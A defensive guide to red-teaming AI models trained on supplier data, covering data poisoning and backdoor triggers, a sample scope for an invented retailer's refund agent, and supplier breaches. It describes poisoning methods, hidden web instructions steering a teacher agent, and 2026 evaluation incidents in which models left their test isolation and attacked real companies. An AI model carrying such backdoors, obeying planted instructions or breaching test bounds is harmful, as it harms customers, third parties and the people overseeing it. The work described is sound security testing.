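# Red-teaming a model trained on third-party data: scoping the engagement, showing what a compromised supplier could do, and advising the client

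## Third-party training data and the questions a red team is hired to answer

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Developers feed it text, images or records of finished tasks and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the examples. Few organisations produce all of these examples themselves. Most also collect pages from the public web, download published datasets, pay labelling firms whose workers write and compare answers, or buy recorded sessions of AI agents (programs that carry out a task step by step with software tools). A training data supplier is an outside party that delivers such material.

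A supplier is compromised when someone hostile can alter what it delivers. That person might be an employee with a grudge, an intruder in the supplier's systems, or someone from whom the supplier gets its material. A compromise doesn't change the file format or the invoice the client receives.

The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), a guidance sheet from several governments' security agencies, warns that a model learns its rules for making decisions from its training data, so anyone who can tamper with the data can tamper with the rules. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run for the US intelligence agencies, says it is impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and outside models it relies on. It recommends that organisations have a dedicated AI red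 team (testers who play the attacker) or a certification body test models before critical use.

Large developers also buy data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model was trained on commercially licensed datasets and on private datasets from other third parties, but doesn't name the suppliers.

### Where outside data enters a model

Training a large language model happens in stages, and a supplier can reach the model at any of them.

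In pretraining, a model learns general patterns by predicting the next token, a word or part of one, across an enormous collection of text. For Claude Opus 5, that collection held more than ten trillion tokens. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that datasets of this kind are too large for people to scrutinise. It is also unclear who counts as a supplier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, points out that a dataset publisher may provide only a list of web addresses. Anyone who later buys one of those domains can change what the client downloads without dealing with the client or the publisher.

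The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers so that it behaves like an assistant instead of merely continuing text. The datasets are far smaller, and people usually write or select the examples with some care. But organisations typically rely on crowdsourcing or open-source contributors for this material and find it hard to vet, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) adds that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who produce fine-tuning data, but concedes that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of this much less than that of tampering with the web.

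Preference data works more indirectly. Workers see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the main model to score well with it. A false comparison therefore changes what the main model is rewarded for, rather than giving it text to imitate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the company engages workers through outside data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. So the same kind of supplier can influence both a model's training and its testing, and a red team should at least ask about that.

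The newest channel is the training environment. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in this trade for the research group Epoch AI, describe an environment as the set of actions a model can take, together with the surroundings that determine their effects. In a copy of a spreadsheet program, for example, the task might be to build a pivot table of revenue by region. A grader, usually automatic, scores each attempt by comparing the result with a reference solution, and training reinforces whatever scores well. Developers also use successful runs as examples for supervised training. A compromised supplier at this stage could tamper with the recorded runs, the environment, or the grader.

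Firms that used to sell mainly human-labelled data, including Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, now also sell environments. Mercor, which has suffered a breach, advertises in *Frontier data for frontier AI* that the top five AI labs use it. Barber and Denain report that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to buy environments that other developers are buying too, and one bad product could reach several models. Barber and Denain also report that sellers often don't know whether a customer uses their product for reinforcement learning or to generate examples, so the red team has to ask the client.

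Researchers have already tried attacks at all of these stages in the laboratory. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) lists published work on pretraining, instruction tuning, preference data and the fine-tuning of agents. A company that only fine-tunes another developer's model controls just the later stages and inherits whatever went into the earlier ones.

### What an attacker might want from poisoned data

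Data poisoning is an attack in which an adversary uses control over part of the training data to change how the trained model behaves. The examples the adversary inserts or alters are called poisoned samples. Ordinary bad data is much more common, because tired workers mislabel things and web pages contain nonsense. A sample is poisoned only if someone inserted or altered it to produce an effect, and the intended effects can differ widely.

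The crudest aim is to make the model worse at its job overall, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning. Early researchers did this to spam filters by training them on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email, after which the filters began to throw away legitimate email. Such an attack can do real damage, but it shows up in ordinary performance figures, so a client who compares the new model with the old one will usually notice it.

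A subtler attacker leaves the model competent and shifts one belief or preference for everyone who uses it. Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, a paper from Google, imagine someone who buys expired web domains that once carried articles about a politician and fills them with praise, so that a model trained on the web gives favorable answers about that politician. They call this a backdoor, but it seems better to distinguish it from one because it involves no secret cue. Any user who asks about the politician gets the slanted answer, and so would a tester who asked. *PoisonForge* (2026) is a benchmark for a related attack in which about 1% of the fine-tuning examples carry the attacker's content. The attacker wants a model that inserts this content whenever it performs one particular kind of task and behaves normally on the rest.

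Strictly speaking, a backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. The trigger can be a rare word, a whole sentence or a style of writing. For image models, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also lists visual patterns too faint for people to notice. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings to set off backdoors in face recognition. An attacker wants a trigger that hardly ever occurs by accident.

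### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

In a harmless test case, Souly and colleagues trained a language model on poisoned samples so that it would answer in English as usual but switch to German whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt.

The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger in which the planted behaviour appears, which here means that the model switches to German. Clean accuracy is the share of trials without the trigger in which the model behaves normally. It has little to do with whether the answers are correct, so a model that gets every sum wrong but answers in English still has perfect clean accuracy. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of trials with a similar but wrong cue in which the model behaves normally, and it indicates how precisely the model has learned the trigger. In several of these runs, the attack success rate came close to 100%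 with no loss of clean accuracy or near-trigger accuracy.

Suppose a client tests such a model on its usual 10,000 questions, of which a healthy model gets 90% right. Nobody at the client knows the trigger, so none of the questions contains it, and the backdoored model also scores 90%. Even if one question contained the trigger by a fluke and the examiner marked the German answer wrong, the score would fall by at most the share of questions with the trigger multiplied by the attack success rate, or 0.01 of a percentage point. Chance variation in which questions are on the test moves the score by about 0.3 of a point, thirty times as much. More questions of the same kind won't help, because they only measure more exactly how the model behaves without the trigger.

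High near-trigger accuracy makes the trigger harder to find, because a guess that comes close gets an ordinary English answer and the tester can't tell it was close. This is partly why the accuracy figures that reveal a degraded model give little assurance that a model has no backdoor. Backdoors may still be detectable by methods that examine the data or the model's weights, but experiments are needed to determine how well those methods work.

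### Three attacks that people confuse with supplier compromise

A poisoned training sample works differently from the malicious software package that clients tend to think of when they hear "supply chain attack". Training pipelines depend on many outside libraries, and a hostile one can steal passwords or install malware as soon as it runs. A poisoned sample is a paragraph of text or a recorded session. It may contain no code, and it has no effect until training on it changes the model's behaviour. Malware scanners aren't designed to detect it. An intruder might combine the two attacks by using a hostile package to get into a supplier and then altering the data there.

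A tampered model file is easier to mistake for poisoning, because the result can be identical. Fabian and Crisp describe a model that grades student essays and gives top marks to any essay containing the word "Serendipity". In one version of the story a student gets access to the finished model and retrains it. In the other, an attacker alters the essays on which the developers train. Pupils would see no difference between the two graders. An investigator would: in the version with the student, the file in use no longer matches the one that the developers produced, and a comparison of digital fingerprints can expose the swap. With poisoned essays the developers made the bad file themselves, in an honest training run, and every fingerprint matches. (Some model files can also run code when a user opens them, which brings the matter back to malware.)

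Indirect prompt injection is hostile text that a model reads while in use. Fabian and Crisp give the example of a phishing email containing white text on a white background, invisible to the recipient, that instructs an AI filter to classify the message as legitimate. This attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, so deleting the email removes the problem, whereas a backdoor is in the weights and is present in every copy of the model. A backdoor's trigger can also arrive in an email or a web page, so an incident that looks like prompt injection may have its cause in the training data.

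### How a red team differs from other testers

The term "red team" comes from the US military of the early 1960s, whose war games had a red side that represented the Soviet Union. Security teams later borrowed it. Fabian and Crisp explain that red teaming at Google means simulating an attack from end to end. The testers play an attacker with a specific goal in a specific scenario and follow the attempt through the whole system. They also watch whether the defenders notice the attack and what happens next.

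An auditor, unlike a red team, compares an organisation's practice with a written standard. For training data, an auditor might check whether the contract requires the supplier to report breaches and whether the client has kept records of each delivery. These findings are useful, but a client can meet every requirement and still train on whatever a compromised supplier sends. A penetration tester tries to break into particular systems, such as the storage that receives deliveries. That is useful too, but a hostile supplier doesn't need to break in, because the client has already given it an account for delivering files.

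A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, so developers can compare models under the same conditions. It includes no adversary unless its designers added one, and the German example shows what a conventional benchmark will miss.

The term "red teaming" has no settled meaning. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues defines it as any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often with adversarial methods, so a firm that only typed hostile prompts into the finished model could fairly call that red teaming. Fabian and Crisp would call it adversarial testing, which they think the engineering team should be doing anyway. A client that wants to know about its suppliers should therefore write four questions into the contract.

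1. **Can a compromised supplier change the model?** The answer depends on how many poisoned samples the supplier could deliver and at what stage they would enter. The necessary number can be small: Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in pretraining. The attack success rate is the main measure here, with clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy to show whether the change stays hidden.

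2. **Would the change survive to release?** Poisoned data may enter early, with a good deal of clean training still to come. Persistence is the term for whether a planted behaviour lasts through that later training. A backdoor that works on the day of poisoning and has faded by launch is a much smaller problem for the client, so the red team has to test the model in the state in which users will get it.

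3. **Would the client notice?** There are several chances to do so: when the data arrives, during training, in the tests before release, and in use. The red team needs to know which checks the client really runs, how often they catch poisoned samples, and how many false alarms the staff will put up with before they stop looking.

4. **What should the client do about it?** Options range from keeping better records of where data came from to dropping a supplier, or giving the model fewer powers in case it is compromised after all. That last option deserves a hearing because, as Reese and colleagues report, defenders who find a backdoor and try to remove it still cannot be certain that the model is clean. Each recommendation should therefore come with an estimate of the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the control is in place.

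## How the engagement is scoped

Before testing starts, the red team and the client agree in writing which data and systems the testers will work on, which attacker they will play, what they must not do, and what result will count as a success. In the invented example used here, the client is an online retailer that fine-tunes a customer-service agent on 40,000 recorded conversations. The agent can issue refunds by itself. Supplier A, a labelling firm, delivers 10,000 of the conversations, and the other 30,000 come from the retailer's own help desk. The base model comes from an outside developer.

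### Mapping who can change the data

Purchasing records are a good place to start, but they list only companies that invoice the client. Supplier A may hire freelancers, or buy half its conversations from a firm the retailer has never heard of. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance on AI supply chains co-signed by agencies from seven other countries, advises organisations to identify subcontractors and distributors as well as direct suppliers.

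The map has to follow each batch of data to the training run, because changes can happen at any point and often leave no trace. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives the example of a vendor that alters its cleaning procedure. The client sees no new version number, and the altered data enters the training set unless the client's software records the state of the source when it fetches the data. The client's own engineers can also cause a silent change, for example by adding a routing rule to the import software that alters the mix of training data while the sources and training code stay the same.

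The retailer's map might look like this:

| Material | Who can change it before the retailer has it | Who can change it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 conversations from supplier A | A's writers, reviewers and administrators; A's subcontractors; an intruder at any of them | Anyone with the upload account; the retailer's data engineers |
| 30,000 help-desk conversations | Customers; help-desk staff; the company that runs the chat software | The retailer's data engineers |
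| Base model | Its developer; everyone who supplied that developer with data | The site that hosts the download; the retailer's machine-learning engineers |
| Test questions | Whoever wrote them, which could include supplier A | The retailer's testing staff |

The help-desk conversations belong in scope even though the retailer owns them. Customers write half of every conversation, so anyone who opens a chat can put text into next year's training data. The test questions belong in scope too, because some of them may come from supplier A's deliveries. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a comparison with reference data is invalid if someone has tampered with the reference data too.

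For each kind of material, the red team also asks what evidence the client holds about its history. Many clients will offer checksums, short digital fingerprints of files. A matching checksum shows that the retailer received the file supplier A sent, but not what happened to the file before that. Dated snapshots of each delivery are more useful because they let the testers work on exactly the data that went into production. Cesarano and Monperrus name DVC and lakeFS as examples of software for keeping such snapshots. If the client has no snapshots, the red team records this as a finding before the test begins.

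### Choosing the harm and the attacker

The client should choose the harm before the testers choose an attack. Otherwise, the testers will tend to pick whatever makes the most impressive demonstration. One way to list the possible harms is to go through the agent's permissions and ask how each could be misused. The retailer's agent can issue refunds, so it could pay people who aren't owed money. It could also refuse refunds to customers who deserve them, which would save money at first but lead to complaints later. It can look up orders, so it could give out another customer's address. Fabian and Crisp observe that an attack that seems fairly benign against a model in isolation can be catastrophic when the model is part of a larger product. The retailer decides that it cares most about refunds to people who aren't owed them.

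The scope statement also covers who could cause that harm and what they would need. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) is a good model for this because it defines attackers on AI agents by what they can access and what they know. Its hostile data provider controls a small fraction of the recorded sessions that a developer uses to fine-tune an agent. This attacker never sees the model's weights or the details of the training run, but needs to know what input the agent receives and which commands it can issue, because a command in the wrong format fails.

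An insider at supplier A would know this from the first day, because supplier A can't write realistic refund conversations unless the retailer explains how the refund command works. The scope also needs to state what access the insider has. A freelance writer might contribute 300 conversations, each read by a reviewer, while an administrator might be able to edit all 10,000 after review.

An intruder at supplier A could gain the administrator's access, but would then have to find the retailer's instructions without being noticed. Fabian and Crisp describe attacks that need internal access as the work of either a malicious insider or someone with the security skills to break in and move from system to system. People with those skills are rarer than annoyed freelancers, but may be better funded.

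An attacker further upstream may have no access to supplier A and still corrupt its data. Boisvert and colleagues describe developers who save money on human demonstrations by having a strong AI agent, the teacher, carry out tasks while software records it. An attacker who controls a web page the teacher visits can hide instructions there. The teacher follows them, and the recording of its bad behaviour goes into another model's training set. The retailer should therefore ask whether supplier A's conversations come from people or an agent and, if an agent, which pages and tools it could reach.

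The delivery channel is the final place to examine. Somebody who steals the upload password can replace a file after all of supplier A's checks. If supplier A signs its files digitally, the retailer can detect the swap, but a signature doesn't help against an insider who changes the data before it is signed. The choice of attacker therefore largely determines which defences the engagement can evaluate.

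The administrator at supplier A is a good choice of attacker for the retailer's first engagement. This attacker has wide access and good knowledge, so if the retailer's own checks stop the administrator, they will probably stop a single freelancer too, but not necessarily the other way round. Fabian and Crisp report that Google's red team uses intelligence about real attackers to choose its exercises, and a client with such evidence may have reason to choose a different attacker.

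### Fixing the training stage and the success criteria

Supplier A's conversations enter at supervised fine-tuning, so the engagement should test that stage. The base model might also contain a backdoor, but testing for one means simulating a different attacker, and Boisvert and colleagues treat that case separately in their experiments. The scope statement should explicitly exclude the base model. Otherwise someone will later read a good result on supplier A's data as a good result for the whole model.

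The parties have to agree on numerical success criteria before anyone trains anything, so that they don't end up disputing whether a planted behaviour that appears in, say, 12% of trials counts as a success. They also need a definition of a successful attack that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the agent performed the malicious action and used the attacker's web address, so that sensitive data would have reached the attacker. For the retailer, the equivalent is a particular refund command in the agent's log, and a reply that merely sounds too generous doesn't count.

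For refund fraud against the retailer, an attack success rate of 10% is a reasonable threshold for concern, because a fraudster who knows the trigger can open another chat whenever an attempt fails. If each attempt works with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10%, 22 chats give the fraudster a 90% chance of a refund. A client whose systems block a customer after two or three odd requests could justify a higher threshold.

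The scope also needs to define what counts as the client noticing. Otherwise, people will count a vague suspicion about the March delivery as a detection once they know about the test. The retailer can require that a staff member who doesn't know about the test files a written concern identifying the delivery or the model before the model's planned launch date.

### Why testers assume the supplier is already compromised

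The retailer can give the red team permission to attack its own systems but not supplier A's, because buying supplier A's data doesn't make the retailer the owner of supplier A's computers. Breaking into a computer without its owner's consent is a crime in most countries, and bribing or tricking one of supplier A's employees into altering a file raises similar problems. Most engagements of this kind therefore use an assumed compromise, a test that assumes someone hostile already controls what the supplier delivers.

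The client loses less than it might seem when the testers assume that supplier A is compromised instead of trying to break in. Suppose the testers had consent and did break in after three weeks. The client would learn that one team got in once, through a hole that supplier A would presumably then close. It still wouldn't know whether poisoned conversations can change its agent. The client does give up any estimate of how likely a compromise is. The findings will have the form "if an administrator at supplier A alters 200 conversations, this happens", and the client needs other evidence, such as the record of incidents at data suppliers, to judge how likely that alteration is.

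The testers can lawfully run the test in two ways. The first is a simulation, in which they alter some of the conversations in a copy of a past delivery and put it through a copy of the client's intake and training. Only the client has to agree, although its lawyers should check that supplier A's licence and the privacy rules on customer conversations allow the copying.

A simulation doesn't test anything on supplier A's side, including whether its reviewers would have caught the altered conversations or whether it would have told the retailer. The copy of the pipeline may also differ from the real one in ways that matter, such as a skipped check or an older version of a filter. Cesarano and Monperrus note that developers can't reproduce a trained model bit for bit, so even a perfect copy would give the testers a different model from the one in service. The simulation therefore provides evidence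 about the retailer's process, but it can't show whether the agent talking to customers today already has a backdoor.

In a joint exercise, supplier A consents in writing and takes part. A manager there might let a tester work as a writer for a week and submit altered conversations, which then pass through supplier A's review and the usual upload to a quarantined area at the retailer. This tests what a simulation misses. But the people at supplier A who know about the exercise may be more careful than usual, and supplier A's consent doesn't cover its subcontractors or the company that hosts its servers. The exercise also doesn't test how hard it would be for a real intruder to get in, unless supplier A separately agrees to a penetration test.

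Unlike a simulation, a joint exercise could also let an altered conversation slip into data that supplier A sells to other customers. The testers should therefore work only on a batch that supplier A prepares for the exercise and sells to nobody.

Supplier A has some reason to refuse a joint exercise, since it could lose a customer if the exercise goes badly. A client that wants the option should raise it when negotiating the contract. In most cases, starting with a simulation seems sensible because it is cheaper. If the simulation shows that a few hundred altered conversations have no effect on the agent, a joint exercise becomes much less urgent.

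### What went wrong at testing vendors in 2026

Even a simulation needs containment, because the testers will deliberately train a model to misbehave and then give it tools. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers found that tests they thought were sealed off had reached real companies.

Irregular is a startup that runs hacking tests on new models for the largest AI developers. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when Irregular's environment turned out to have an open internet connection. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In four runs, Claude couldn't reach its fictional target, found a real company whose web domain had the same name, and broke into that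 company instead, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In a separate run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic found these runs only when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed an escape of its own. The two victims Anthropic had been able to contact by then hadn't noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search of about 481 million transcripts found a fourth case, from January. Models from OpenAI and Meta attacked a real website through Irregular's environment because a fictional target had the same name as the site.

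Each party described the cause a little differently. Anthropic wrote of a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Meta said that Irregular had incorrectly allowed its model onto the internet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular stressed this was not a "sandbox escape". Irregular's chief executive later told Bloomberg that nobody had configured the isolation controls for these tests, according to EconoTimes's summary, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. These accounts are compatible, and they describe isolation that two organisations relied on and neither checked.

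The UK's AI Security Institute had a different problem. It had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its instructions listed the networks that the models could attack and several that they couldn't, but included no rule about how to use the open internet (OpenAI, 2026). The institute identified 19 events in which models went out of bounds, two of them by an OpenAI model. The tests began on July 25. Monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on July 28, and the institute contained the activity about an hour later. It then paused its riskiest hacking tests, and by October it had tightened internet access and begun to monitor tests in real time (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

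A refund agent is much less likely than a hacking model to scan 9,000 computers. These tests all rewarded persistence in breaking into things, and most ran without the usual safeguards. But the underlying mistakes were ordinary, and a data red team could easily make them. For example, its test agent might have a live connection to a payment system that everyone believes is a dummy, or an invented customer in the test data might have a real person's email address. A written scope can prevent such mistakes if it makes one named person responsible for checking that the test is isolated before each run.

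### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement are the written terms that say what the testers may do, to which systems, and when they must stop. For this work they begin with the planted behaviour, or payload, which should do no damage even if every other precaution fails. A switch into German, as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, is about as harmless as a payload can be, but it may not alarm a client who is worried about refunds. A reasonable compromise is to train the agent to issue refunds with a reason code that exists only in the test environment. If the test model reached real customers, the live payment system would reject the code. Any web address in the test data should likewise use one of the domain names that internet standards reserve for examples, so that it can't belong to somebody.

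The test environment should have no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices the company now requires of outside firms that run hacking tests on its unreleased models. The only connection out of the environment should go to the model, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. Each prompt should state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), which can be false. A retailer that trains and runs its test model on its own machines doesn't need any outside connection. It should also replace the refund tool with a dummy that records commands and moves no money.

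Instructions can't be the main barrier, though. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, cautions against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. This applies especially to a model that the testers have trained to break the rules.

Testers must be able to find every conversation they have altered. It is better to do this with a separate register that holds a fingerprint of each altered conversation, stored where neither the client's filters nor the training software can read it. Tagging each conversation would be simplest, but the filters might catch the tag instead of the poison, and the test would exaggerate how good the filters are. The agent could also learn to respond to the tag.

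No test model may go into service. A written rule may not be enough to prevent this, because a backdoored model is designed to look exactly like a good release candidate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a registry of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved. If the retailer's deployment software accepts only models from such a registry, the testers can keep theirs out of service by storing them elsewhere.

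Once the client has accepted the findings and any incident investigation has ended, the testers destroy the altered conversations and the weights of every model they trained on them. This includes intermediate checkpoints, backups and cached copies, which people tend to forget. The testers should keep the register of fingerprints so that the client can search for stray copies later without keeping the poisoned material.

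The test should stop at once if the test environment connects to any outside system, an altered conversation appears in a production folder, or a real customer is affected. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, also covers near-misses, in which nothing bad happened but easily could have. It makes sense to stop for those too. The testers should also stop if they find poisoned samples that they didn't plant, because the client then has a real incident and further tampering by the red team would spoil the evidence. The parties should practise the shutdown procedure before they need it.

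Only a small group at the client should know about the test, because staff who expect an attack can't show whether they would notice one unprompted. But a data reviewer who finds the altered conversations will reasonably conclude that supplier A is hostile, and might stop a payment or call the police. So the group needs someone who would hear about the discovery quickly and has the authority to step in. For the retailer, four people are probably enough: the heads of security and machine learning, a lawyer, and the manager who deals with supplier A.

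### What published guidance covers

No single published document gives a red team all of this. The most general is NIST's SP 800-115 (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008), an overview of techniques for testing systems and networks for security weaknesses. It predates large language models by a decade. Newer guidance mostly concerns either suppliers or test environments.

| Guidance | Intended readers | Use in this engagement | Treatment of data suppliers |
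|---|---|---|---|
| Souppaya and Scarfone | Testers of ordinary computer systems | Planning and running technical tests | Written before the modern trade in training data |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre, on supply chains | Organisations that buy or build AI | Supply map, quarantine of outside data, questions for suppliers | Risks and controls, for the buyer to apply |
| Anthropic, practices for partners | Firms that run hacking tests on its models | Isolation, wording of limits, live monitoring | None |
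| NIST, NSA and CISA | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Restricted networks, shutdown, incident reporting | A reference to existing supply-chain practice |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre, on test environments | Organisations that test AI for cyber security work | Short-lived passwords, shutdown drills, human oversight | Outside its stated purpose, which is containing agents under test |

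The US agencies' document covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. A footnote classes the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, since an adversary directed them, so a backdoor doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident. The agencies have a sensible reason to separate sabotage from a model's own misbehaviour, but a client that copies the definition into its incident plan could be left without a procedure for a poisoned agent.

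Other publications provide vocabulary for the scope statement. The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, assigns a code to each kind of attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre links data poisoning to five of these codes. It links its supply-chain guidance as a whole to the entry on AI supply chain compromise in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Citing these codes and entries makes it easier for another team to compare the scope statement with its own work. The software security group OWASP publishes a *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* and an *AI Testing Guide*. MITRE and OWASP revise their material, so the scope statement should give the version and date of anything it cites.

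The European Central Bank has a more demanding framework for banks in the European Union, TIBER-EU, in which a red team imitates attackers that the particular bank is likely to face. Data red teams can choose attackers the same way, and can also keep most of the staff unaware of the test. They shouldn't test live systems, as TIBER-EU does. A bank can remove a tester's access when the exercise ends, but a poisoned agent in service would be dealing with real customers until then.

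### A scope statement for the invented retailer

The retailer chooses a simulation and allows the testers to alter up to 200 conversations, which is 2% of supplier A's delivery and 0.5% of the full training set. An administrator could alter far more, but each extra altered conversation gives a reviewer another chance to spot the tampering. The statement fits on one page.

| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
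| Question | Could a compromised supplier A make our agent issue refunds that customers aren't owed, and would we notice before release? |
| Attacker | An administrator at supplier A who can edit finished conversations and knows our refund command, but has no access to our systems or model weights |
| Form of test | Assumed compromise, simulated on a copy of our intake and fine-tuning pipeline. Nobody contacts or attacks supplier A. |
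| In scope | A copy of supplier A's last delivery (10,000 conversations), of which testers may alter up to 200; copies of our 30,000 help-desk conversations, unaltered |
| Out of scope | Backdoors in the base model; supplier A's own security; the agent now in service |
| The model has changed if | The test refund code appears in at least 10% of trials with the trigger, clean accuracy is at least 99%, and the score on our usual test is within one point of a model trained without the altered conversations. We measure this on the version that we would otherwise release. |
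| We have noticed if | Someone outside the informed group files a written concern about the delivery or the model before the planned release date |
| Payload | A refund command with a reason code that our live payment system rejects |
| Environment | No internet access and a dummy refund tool. The red team's lead checks both before every run and signs the log. |
| Test data | A register, stored apart from the data, holds a fingerprint of every altered conversation |
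| Release | No model from this test may enter the registry of approved models |
| Stop at once if | The test environment contacts any outside system; altered data appears in production; the test affects a customer; anyone finds poisoned samples that we didn't plant; a near-miss occurs |
| Informed group | Heads of security and machine learning, company lawyer, supplier manager. Any of them can stop the test. |
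| Afterwards | Within 30 days of accepting the findings, the red team destroys all altered data and test weights, including backups, and confirms this in writing. It keeps the register and the results. If an incident is open, destruction waits. |
| Authorised by | The retailer's chief executive and the red team's director, with signatures and dates |

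## What incidents and field measurements show about suppliers

The retailer's test assumes that supplier A has been compromised, so an assessor has to judge how likely that is from incidents at real companies and from the few studies that measured a route into training data outside the laboratory. Most of the recent incidents involve theft, which matters here because an intruder who can read a supplier's files may also be able to change them. But an incident notice that confirms an intruder read files often doesn't establish whether the intruder could change them.

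### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company had confirmed a security breach by April 2, 2026. The article names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers but doesn't report how they responded.

The attack started two steps further up the supply chain. LiteLLM is a free software library that connects applications to AI services, and programmers typically download it millions of times a day. Its makers check and publish each release with an automated system, which ran a security scanner from another developer, Trivy, as one of the checks. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's two leaders explain that they hadn't fixed which version of Trivy to use, and that the system ran one that attackers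 had tampered with. Every step of the system shared one environment, which held the passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers took these and used them to put two malicious versions of the library on PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), those versions searched any computer that ran them for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent what they found to a web domain unconnected with the company.

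Accounts of how long the malicious packages were available differ but are mostly compatible. LiteLLM dates the first malicious version to March 24, 2026, at 10:39 UTC, and says that PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), a blogger who covered the attack that day, put the exposure at "just a few hours". PyPI and LiteLLM didn't finish deleting the packages until 16:00 UTC, and LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the library before then to check for infection. An assessor checking whether a supplier was exposed should use the longer window, which ends at 16:00 UTC. The supplier may also have installed LiteLLM without choosing to, because other software can fetch it automatically.

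The attackers also seem to have tried to slow the response. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by FutureSearch, which first reported the problem to PyPI, describes hundreds of bots flooding the public discussion with spam.

Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports said that the gang might also have some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Nolan writes that it wasn't clear how Lapsus$ got the data. Mercor hadn't confirmed that the gang got in through the malicious package, though that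 is the obvious explanation.

Outsiders got into a major training data supplier, but nothing in Mercor's statement or the gang's claims suggests that anyone altered data on its way to a customer. This is weak evidence that the data is intact, because an extortion gang makes its money by telling the victim what it has, while someone who had altered training data would want to hide it. A stolen database password may let its holder write as well as read, and a list of stolen items rarely includes that detail. To find out whether an intruder changed anything, investigators need a copy of the data from before the intrusion, or a log of changes that the intruder couldn't edit. Mercor's outside investigation was still under way when Nolan wrote.

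### Fireworks AI and what its customers lost

Fireworks AI runs open AI models for other companies and trains models on data that those companies upload. It stores its customers' data but doesn't sell them any, so it isn't a training data supplier in the sense used here. But it holds datasets right before training, which makes it one of the best places for an attacker to alter them.

On October 6, 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the notices that the affected companies issued. In its first notice, Fireworks admitted that the intruder had reached keys and tokens that customers had stored for evaluation jobs, but said there was no evidence of access to datasets or training data. In a longer account on November 9, Fireworks reported that the intruder had reached datasets and unfinished model weights for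 a limited number of customers. It also disclosed a second intrusion, on October 24, through a cloud company that hosted its development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money. Fireworks links the activity to a trade in stolen access to language models.

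The news also got gradually worse for Notion, which makes workplace software. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) records that on November 2 Fireworks told Notion that some data had been stolen, which turned out to be artificial test data. On November 6 Fireworks warned that the intruders might also have reached customer data, and by November 8 Notion knew that they had accessed transcripts of its customers' chats with its AI. A supplier's first notice is therefore best read as a minimum account of the breach. If supplier A reports a breach and says that training data is unaffected, the retailer should ask again a month later.

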